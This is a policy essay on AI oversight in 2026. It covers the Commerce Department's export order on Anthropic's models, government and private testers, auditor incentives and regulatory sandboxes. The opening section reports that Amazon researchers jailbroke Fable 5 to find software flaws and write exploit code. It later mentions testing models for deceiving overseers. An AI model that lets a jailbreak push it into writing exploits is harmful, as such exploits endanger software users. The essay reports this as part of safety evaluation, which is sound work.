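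### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that immediately required it to have a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, which applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

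The cause was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had used to get past Fable 5's safeguards, find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, amounting to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The administration didn't explain its reasoning in public at the time, so most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing the danger down.

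Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can do this by private letter, which takes effect at once and avoids the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, thought the framework was at least plausible on its face.

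The weakest part of the department's legal case is the word "export". Someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad sends questions over the internet and receives answers, but never the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software does not count as an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over such access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It finds this unconvincing because the rules already exempt finished software from the relevant control, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct its code. The regulation also concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered all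 foreigners.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began to restore access the next day. The government could thus keep two models off the market for as long as it wanted on a doubtful legal basis, because a company facing criminal penalties will comply with an order before contesting it.

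Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. It also agreed to give the government access to its frontier models before release, and trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The US centre tested the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but Spencer Fane points out that it set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

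### How voluntary is voluntary?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that the June letter amounted to the compulsory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed. That slightly overstates the case, because Fable 5 was already on sale and the letter worked as a recall. But the models came back only when the government was satisfied, and Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

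The staged release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after Anthropic's models were taken offline, came closer to approval before release, because the administration approved the first partners. As far as is known, the administration only requested this and did not require a licence. OpenAI was in a poor position to refuse, having just seen the government shut down its rival's best product. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

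Supporters of voluntary testing can still cite developers' cooperation before June 2026. AISI obtained models from 2023, and the US centre signed its first agreements in 2024. The US centre had completed its 40-odd evaluations by early May, before any letter from Lutnick. Developers will evidently give government testers access to their models without a direct threat. Cooperation since June is weaker evidence, because nobody can tell whether developers are acting out of goodwill or fear of another letter.

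The episode also makes voluntary testing less attractive to developers. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before launch, and the Commerce Department still withdrew the model. The US centre belongs to the same department, so a developer that shows it an unreleased model is also showing it to the authority that can ban the model. Part of the appeal of an institute without regulatory powers is that companies can be frank with it, and they have less reason to be frank if it shares a department with the regulator.

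### Britain loses access and regains it

AISI has a different weakness, since nearly all the models it wants to test belong to foreign companies. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Both companies had launched models two days before the report. Kelly reports that a senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had previously allowed British testing before release, since AISI worked on Fable 5 before its June launch.

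AISI already lacked access to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It said in a letter published that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

The UK government lobbied for a change. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. AISI was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models he didn't name, according to The Indian Express. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the request to the first report of its reversal. It is less clear how long AISI went without models, and ministers never confirmed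 a general loss of access.

Access was restored within weeks through ordinary diplomacy, which is the reply to the objection that it can be withdrawn. Narayan was careful when asked how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

AISI cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model, and only an act of Parliament could change that. Such a law would help if a developer simply preferred not to share, but much less if Washington told an American company not to, because the company could delay its British launch. British users would then get new models later, and AISI might still not see them early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on privileged access and do more work that needs no permission, such as building up a British testing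 industry and researching how to verify what AI developers and their systems do.

### Money, staff and publication

The US centre has the opposite problem. The companies are subject to American law, but the centre has very few resources. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The director it hired in April 2026 was fired within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Other staff have left too.

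Supporters can fairly answer that a review law would face the same shortage. Congress could order the government to examine every frontier model and still fail to pay for the staff to do it, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would. The centre can also get more money without testing becoming mandatory, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to provide it. The NSA, which sets the threshold under the June order, doesn't depend on the centre's budget. But its role under the order is limited to hacking, so a staff shortage at the centre matters most for biological weapons and other dangers that the order leaves out.

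The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely individual AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Developers' confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because the centre used to publish reports while its agreements with them were in force. Without the reports, neither Congress nor other scientists can judge whether the centre's tests are any good. A voluntary system could fix this if the agreements required the centre to publish its reports, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, though developers would have to consent.

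The harder objection is that the centre may not be independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a better-funded centre would be of limited use to others if the White House controlled its findings.

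Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation that works on technology, raised a more basic doubt in the same report. He asked what role government testing plays when the largest developers are also being encouraged to build their own evaluation teams and hire outside firms. The strongest answer is that government institutes have classified knowledge, which outside firms mostly lack. For the rest of the work, a government institute has to show that it does something private testers cannot do as well, which is hard for the US centre because it has published no results.

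## The case for accredited private testers

Supporters of private testing begin with the US centre's shortage of money and staff. Private firms can raise capital, match developers' salaries and hire more people as orders come in. If several firms offer the same service, a developer can switch when one is slow, so a backlog at one firm need not delay every release. Developers, not taxpayers, pay for the tests. The state still decides how much danger is acceptable and checks the firms that do the testing.

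The case for accredited private testers is stronger over several years than over several months. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them already work for a developer, an institute or an existing tester. Higher pay can move them between employers quickly, but training new testers takes time.

Payment is also the plan's weak point, because a tester paid by the companies it examines has a reason to please them. A tester with a reputation for finding problems may lose clients to one that finds fewer.

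### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the best-known version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
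3. The law obliges each developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but the developer chooses which one.
4. The chosen regulator writes the detailed requirements, builds its own testing tools and supervises the developer directly.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that no longer achieves the outcome.

Private regulators would compete on price, speed and convenience. Hadfield and Clark say these regulators would not compete on quality, because a regulator that let its clients fall short of requirements would lose its licence. In a later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they add that a private regulator could hold licences in many countries, so governments with similar requirements could share regulators. A government with unusual requirements would pay more or have to do the work itself. Hadfield and Clark also accept that such markets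 won't work in all circumstances.

The last step is the hardest to apply to frontier models. A government can compare car regulators by counting their clients' crashes, but it can't compare AI testers by counting engineered epidemics, which it hopes will never happen. A lax tester could therefore keep a clean record, and its licence, for years. To catch it earlier, officials would have to repeat a sample of its tests themselves, which takes the expertise the state was trying to get from private testers. Checking a sample would still require a much smaller staff than the NSA would need under Gottheimer's bill.

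*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding developers for using a private regulator instead of requiring them to hire one. A government commission would license several private bodies, audit them periodically and decide whether to renew their licences. Developers that met a body's standards would be protected from certain lawsuits, and the body could revoke that protection if they stopped complying. This avoids a fight over compulsory testing but shifts some of the risk to the public, because someone harmed by a model might have no claim if a body the developer chose had approved it.

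### Laws in California, Illinois and the EU

An early version of California's SB 813 was close to that proposal. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify models. Judges would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the source of the bill.

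The final bill dropped both certification and the advantage in court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending them. No developer has to hire one. If a model causes harm, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The criteria also refer to an AI system or model "in operation", so the state may accredit firms to examine products already on sale. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

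AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must join a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months. Their reports must list anything they could not see. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit but may accept one afterwards, which an earlier draft would have banned for a year. Licensed accounting firms can follow their own profession's rules instead, which makes it easier for the big firms to enter the market.

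Fees must cover the cost of the register. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Split among twenty auditors, that would be at least $250,000 each per year, which a small research group could hardly afford. But the register also covers auditors of hiring software and other ordinary products, so many more than twenty may share the cost. Gizmodo described the two California bills as approved by the AI industry, which is unsurprising because neither requires developers to have their models tested before release.

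Illinois was the first state to make outside audits compulsory, through the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year later than The Paypers reports. The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must hire an auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the unredacted versions on the developer's premises and take no notes.

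The law bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the audit's methods and lists the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It decides what to redact, but must explain the nature of the redactions and keep the full text. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so officials may find it hard to tell whether a deletion hides a trade secret or something embarrassing to the developer.

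Unlike a pre-release test, an Illinois audit takes place once a year, while developers release several models a year, and a poor result doesn't stop a release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer that promises little will therefore find the audit easier to pass than one that promises a lot. California's SB 53 also makes large developers publish such standards but doesn't require an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois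 law as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws".

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model, in addition to their own tests. This request applies only to the few companies that offer the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, though the code offers a way to show compliance with the AI Act. A developer may skip the outside tests if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code's requirements, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. When testers are scarce, this second exemption allows models to be released without an outside test, whereas an approval rule without a deadline would delay them.

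### Two promises

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered more access than any of these laws requires. In his September 2026 appeal for a slower pace, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Evaluators who stay for months could examine checkpoints and watch how staff use a model internally, so they would be in a position to notice a problem like the Hugging Face break-in. But long stays can lead evaluators to see things as the company does, as can happen to auditors who spend years with one client.

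On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

| | Legal force | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | What becomes public |
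|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | Voluntary | The developer, from organisations the state has designated | The developer, at market rates that don't depend on the result | The organisation's methods and changes in its funding, but not necessarily its findings |
| AB 1405 (California) | Compulsory for auditors from 2029 | The audited company | The audited company | The register of auditors. The audit report goes to the company |
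| SB 315 (Illinois) | Compulsory from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | A summary and a redacted report |
| EU code | Binding on signatories only | The developer | In practice, the developer | At most a summary of the developer's safety report. The full report goes to the Commission |
| Embedded evaluators | A promise | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | No law settles this | Whatever the developer allows |
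| White House Accord | A promise | The signatory, unless it agrees otherwise | No law settles this | Whatever the signatory allows |

The developer chooses the tester in every row. Both states forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

### The testers and their money

METR, a non-profit based in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete without help. It is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. It was first funded by charitable grants and has also done paid work for developers. SecureBio, another non-profit, focuses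 on biological tests.

Private investors can fund testing on a large scale. Irregular, an Israeli security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking abilities for large developers. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million, eight times the yearly budget of the US centre. But its investors expect a return, and its most obvious customers are the companies whose models it tests.

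A tester that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to examine an unreleased model. A developer that dislikes one of METR's reports can offer it less time with the next model or invite someone else. The California and Illinois provisions don't give testers a right to examine a model without the developer's consent. The Illinois auditor has a right to documents, but only after the developer has chosen to hire it.

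Funding can damage trust in a test. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more open.

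### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Its more polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The state accredited the auditors, but each factory hired and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

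Their experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. Under the reform, they assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer pick a friendly one, and auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the second team's.

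Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would let the factory pass. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant.

Factories under the reformed system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The economists think these factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

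### What carries over to AI

State accreditation did not keep the Gujarat auditors honest while their clients chose and paid them. That is a bad sign for California, where designation and registration are the main safeguards. Illinois and the EU code also let developers choose and pay their testers. None of the three assigns testers at random or pays them from a central pool, although a fee on developers could finance such a pool.

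The experiment changed four things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of each. Adopting the central pool without the repeat measurements might bring a much smaller improvement. The repeat measurements also gave the regulator a running estimate of how often its auditors were wrong, which accreditation could not do. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government could use a similar check to decide whose licence to withdraw. AISI or the US centre could do this for AI by repeating a random sample of private testers' work, at far less cost than testing every model.

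Testers' results are in one respect easier to check for AI than for factories, because a developer can keep a fixed copy of a model for a second team to test months later, while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. But the Gujarat auditors measured a quantity with a legal limit, and most dangerous AI abilities have no agreed limit. The results of a test for these abilities also depend on how hard and how skilfully the testers try to draw them out. An AI tester that wanted to please its client could stop trying early and truthfully report that it had found no danger.

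Random assignment also needs a large supply of interchangeable testers. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditors to cover them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an expert on hacking can't replace an expert on viruses. A public body could still choose a suitable tester from a short list, so that the developer doesn't make the choice. Developers would object to sharing their most valuable secrets with a firm they didn't trust, so such a rule would need strong penalties for leaks. It would also have to guarantee testers access, since a developer that can refuse entry has power over the tester no matter who pays the fee.

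### Federally funded research centres

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes testers that developers neither choose nor pay. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold under Executive Order 14409 and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres, but the government pays for them under long-term agreements that restrict outside work. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

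The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the federal scheme in which outside assessors examine a cloud service before officials authorise it. Liu concedes that an extra assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The centres also meet Gottheimer's objection that outside organisations lack the security clearances for the work.

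Her plan fixes the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat but creates another. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors most of the centres she names, so an assessor that found fault with the NSA's judgment would be criticising part of its own sponsor. A developer in dispute with the department, as Anthropic was after the Pentagon barred it in February, might not see such an assessor as neutral. Having a body outside the department supervise the assessors would reduce that risk, as would publishing their methods as far as secrecy allows.

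## The case for regulatory sandboxes for AI

A private tester can check a product only against existing rules. Supporters of regulatory sandboxes think rules written before anyone understands a technology are often wrong. They want a firm to try its product on a small scale while the regulator watches, so that both learn what the rules should require.

The EU's AI Act is an example of the problem. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations after ChatGPT appeared the following year. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act again, days before its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or grade students, were due to apply. In *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, Pala (2026) reports that lawmakers hurried the change through because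 industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready.

Regulators can use a trial to answer questions that the text of a law leaves open. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a hospital can't tell from the text whether a nurse who accepts hundreds of a program's recommendations per shift is overseeing it. If one ward uses the program for three months, the regulator can see how often nurses overrule it and whether they are right to. The developer learns what it has to change before it sells the program to other hospitals.

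The argument is strongest when the possible harm is limited and repairable. A trial with 200 customers can wrongly refuse at most 200 loans, and the firm can compensate those customers. The argument also assumes that the regulator has enough staff to learn from the trial. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's April 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

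### How a sandbox runs

The EU has set out its sandbox procedure in unusual detail. On 10 November 2026 the Commission adopted an implementing regulation, which fills in the details of a law. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the rules, appear in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), the draft published for comment a year earlier, shows how each step was meant to work.

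A firm starts by filling in a form about itself and its project. Under the draft, the product must not be on the market yet, unless the firm is about to modify it substantially. The authority then weighs five things:

- whether the firm faces a legal or practical difficulty that a sandbox could resolve;
- how much regulators could learn from the project, and whether the lessons would help others in the sector;
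- its benefit to the public;
- how mature and economically viable it is;
- how innovative it is.

The final recitals also let the authority consider its own capacity, so it may turn down a good project if it lacks the staff to supervise it. Small firms have priority and pay nothing unless the project causes exceptional costs. Larger firms may have to cover the cost of their participation. The draft gave the authority three months to decide, and a rejected firm can appeal.

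Next, the firm and the authority agree on a written plan. The draft required the plan to state an end date, the objectives, the legal requirements under examination, the safeguards and, where the risks call for one, a procedure for reporting serious incidents. If the firm wants to try the product on real people, the plan must cover that too. EU law sets no maximum length or number of users, so the two sides negotiate those limits.

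During the trial, the authority gives guidance, keeps records and can ask for more information. It can suspend the trial, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce. The draft also allowed an extension if both sides agreed at least 30 days before the planned end.

After the trial, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, which legal questions came up and how they were resolved. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, presents this documentation as a way to speed up access to the market. But the firm would wait five months, in addition to the trial itself, if the authority used the three months for selection and the two months the draft allowed for the exit report. Gottheimer's bill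 allows at most 60 days for a review. The sandbox is voluntary, though, so a firm can avoid the wait by staying out.

### Article 57 and its moved deadline

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 August 2027. According to Marcelin, a count published in August 2025 found one sandbox running, in Spain, and five in preparation. Four other governments had said they intended to set one up, and 16 hadn't announced any plans.

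The delay makes the sandboxes more useful by giving firms time to prepare in them before the rules for high-risk systems take effect. Under the old timetable, both would have started on the same day. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) gives the new dates for the rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. That leaves four months between the sandbox deadline and the first set of rules. But if a sandbox opened on the last permitted day, a firm that applied immediately and waited three months for an answer would have only one month left. States will therefore help their firms much more by opening sandboxes early.

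A sandbox protects firms from some fines but doesn't exempt them from the law in general. As amended, the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* leaves them liable for any damage to third parties. Authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same protection covers other laws only if the authority responsible for them took an active part in supervising the trial. A company with an AI medical device would therefore want both the medicines regulator and its data protection authority to help supervise the trial.

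High-risk AI in certain regulated products, including cars and aircraft, can't yet enter the sandboxes set up under the EU's AI Act. Under the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the sandbox provisions apply to these products only once the EU has written the Act's requirements into the laws that cover them. Until then, makers of self-driving cars, who might learn a great deal from supervised trials, have to use other schemes.

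The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to open a sandbox for the whole EU. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written in January when this was still a proposal, gave 2028 as the expected start. The final text says only that the office "may" establish one and sets no date.

That sandbox would cover the systems that the AI Office supervises. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists two groups: systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes exceptions for the courts, the police, border control and financial institutions, among others. OpenAI's own chat product could therefore qualify, while a start-up's legal assistant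 running on OpenAI's model would have to apply to a national sandbox. Small firms would have priority at EU level as well, but few of them train general-purpose models, so the priority may make little difference.

### The Council recommendation

An AI product can satisfy the AI Act and still break some other rule. For example, a delivery robot might comply with the Act but be illegal on the pavement. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, according to its press release in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026).

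*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that EU member states agreed on a recommendation on sandboxes on 4 December. It asks governments to set clear conditions on who may take part, who is liable, how to protect confidential information and how a firm can bring its product to market afterwards. It also calls for procedures to stop trials that fail or could cause harm, and for joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Participants may get temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which goes further than the protection from fines in Article 57 of the AI Act.

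Governments can ignore a recommendation, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, thinks it matters more than it seems to and calls it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". If trials in several countries show that a rule is unnecessary, lawmakers will have evidence for removing it.

### Spain and Germany

Spain opened its sandbox in 2025, before any other member state, and admitted 12 high-risk systems. The main public result so far is a set of guidelines on complying with the AI Act, which the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, published in December 2025. The guidelines are the best evidence that supervised trials can help firms that never took part, because AESIA used participants' questions to write advice that anyone can read.

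The guidelines don't show whether the 12 systems were safer or reached customers sooner. Finding out would require comparing them with similar systems outside the sandbox. The participants were also practising for rules that didn't yet apply to them, and which the EU has since postponed. Firms may behave differently when a supervisor can enforce its advice. Even if all 27 member states admitted as many systems, the EU would have only 324 places, and supervising the Spanish group took months.

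Germany's Bundesnetzagentur prepared by simulating a sandbox with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. A simulation is cheap and puts no customers at risk. It can show whether an AI supervisor and a data protection authority give a company conflicting answers, a common worry for firms whose products process personal data. But it can't show whether companies would disclose their real problems, because a company in a simulation has little to lose.

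### Schemes that suspend rules

Outside the EU, governments more often use sandboxes to lift rules temporarily. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to have federal regulations waived or modified for its AI product, after describing the risks and how it would reduce them. The agencies responsible for the regulations would have 90 days to respond, with a possible extension, and OSTP could presume that an agency that didn't respond had no objection. This resembles deemed clearance, except that an agency's silence could lead to the loss of a safeguard rather than the end of a waiting period.

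The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and has not become law. It will lapse in January 2027 with the other unpassed bills, and Cruz would then have to reintroduce it in a committee that Cantwell will probably chair.

Utah has the most instructive American cases. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, signs agreements with individual companies that can waive state rules, reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation. One of the first was with ElizaChat, whose app offers mental health support to teenagers. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the pilot left out drugs with a high risk of abuse.

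The Doctronic agreement is a good example of what a sandbox can do. The rule that a licensed professional must renew a prescription is old and clear, and the company wanted to find out whether patients still needed it. The 250 reviewed renewals give the state a baseline for comparison but may be too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error once in a thousand renewals, doctors would have about a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

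Texas has a similar program, run by its Department of Information Resources, that took effect at the start of 2026. Participants can test a system for up to 36 months and must report every quarter on its performance and on how they are reducing risks. The law's central prohibitions still apply to them, including the ban on systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves. Texas has less experience than Utah, which had been signing agreements for more than a year when the Texas program began.

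In October 2025, the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab that would cover the whole economy and could suspend selected regulations under a licence. The UK already has sandboxes for single sectors, including the medicines regulator's AI Airlock. The government promised not to relax rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property. That leaves mainly rules on professional sign-off, planning and paperwork, where relaxing a rule for a few months is less likely to hurt anyone.

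Vietnam's scheme is based on an AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026 and Decree 142/2026, which followed on 1 May. According to Việt Nam News, a firm applies to a province, a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security, depending on the case. It receives a certificate that states the area, duration and scale of the trial, the conditions for stopping it, and the legal requirements the authority has relaxed. Participants can also obtain exemptions from civil, criminal and administrative liability if they stay within these limits. No other scheme discussed here protects participants as much, and the exemptions could leave an injured person with nobody to claim compensation from.

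Dubai launched its AI Sandbox on 28 October 2026. Local and foreign companies with at least a basic working product can apply until 18 December, and WAM (2026), the state news agency, says that exemptions are possible if the relevant authority approves. WAM also cites research that 74% of companies have not taken their AI projects beyond experiments. The reasons it gives include access to data as well as regulation, so exemptions would solve only part of the problem.

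| Scheme | What the authority can lift | For how long | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 57 | Fines under the AI Act, and under other laws whose authority took part | Until the end date in the plan | The firm |
| SANDBOX Act (US bill) | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | The firm, under laws that remain in force for it |
| Utah | State rules named in the agreement | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 | The firm, under every rule not waived |
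| Texas | State licences and other state rules, except the AI law's central prohibitions | 36 months, longer for good cause | The firm, but the state cannot punish it for breaking a waived rule |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Selected regulations, outside the protected areas | A limited time, not yet fixed | Not yet settled. Breaking the terms could lead to fines |
| Vietnam | Requirements named in the certificate | As the certificate states | The firm, unless the science and innovation law exempts it |
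| Dubai | Decided case by case | Not announced at launch | Not announced at launch |

### Deregulation by trial

Critics fear that governments could use sandboxes to deregulate quietly. A government that couldn't abolish a rule openly could waive it for one firm after another until hardly anyone still followed it. How easily this could happen depends on the sandbox's design. Article 57 makes it difficult, because participants keep their duties and are exempt only from fines. Under the SANDBOX Act it would be easy. A ten-year waiver would outlast the commercial life of almost any AI product, so in practice the company would never return to the ordinary rules. Agencies would also have a deadline for refusing a waiver, and a company could appeal a refusal to the OSTP.

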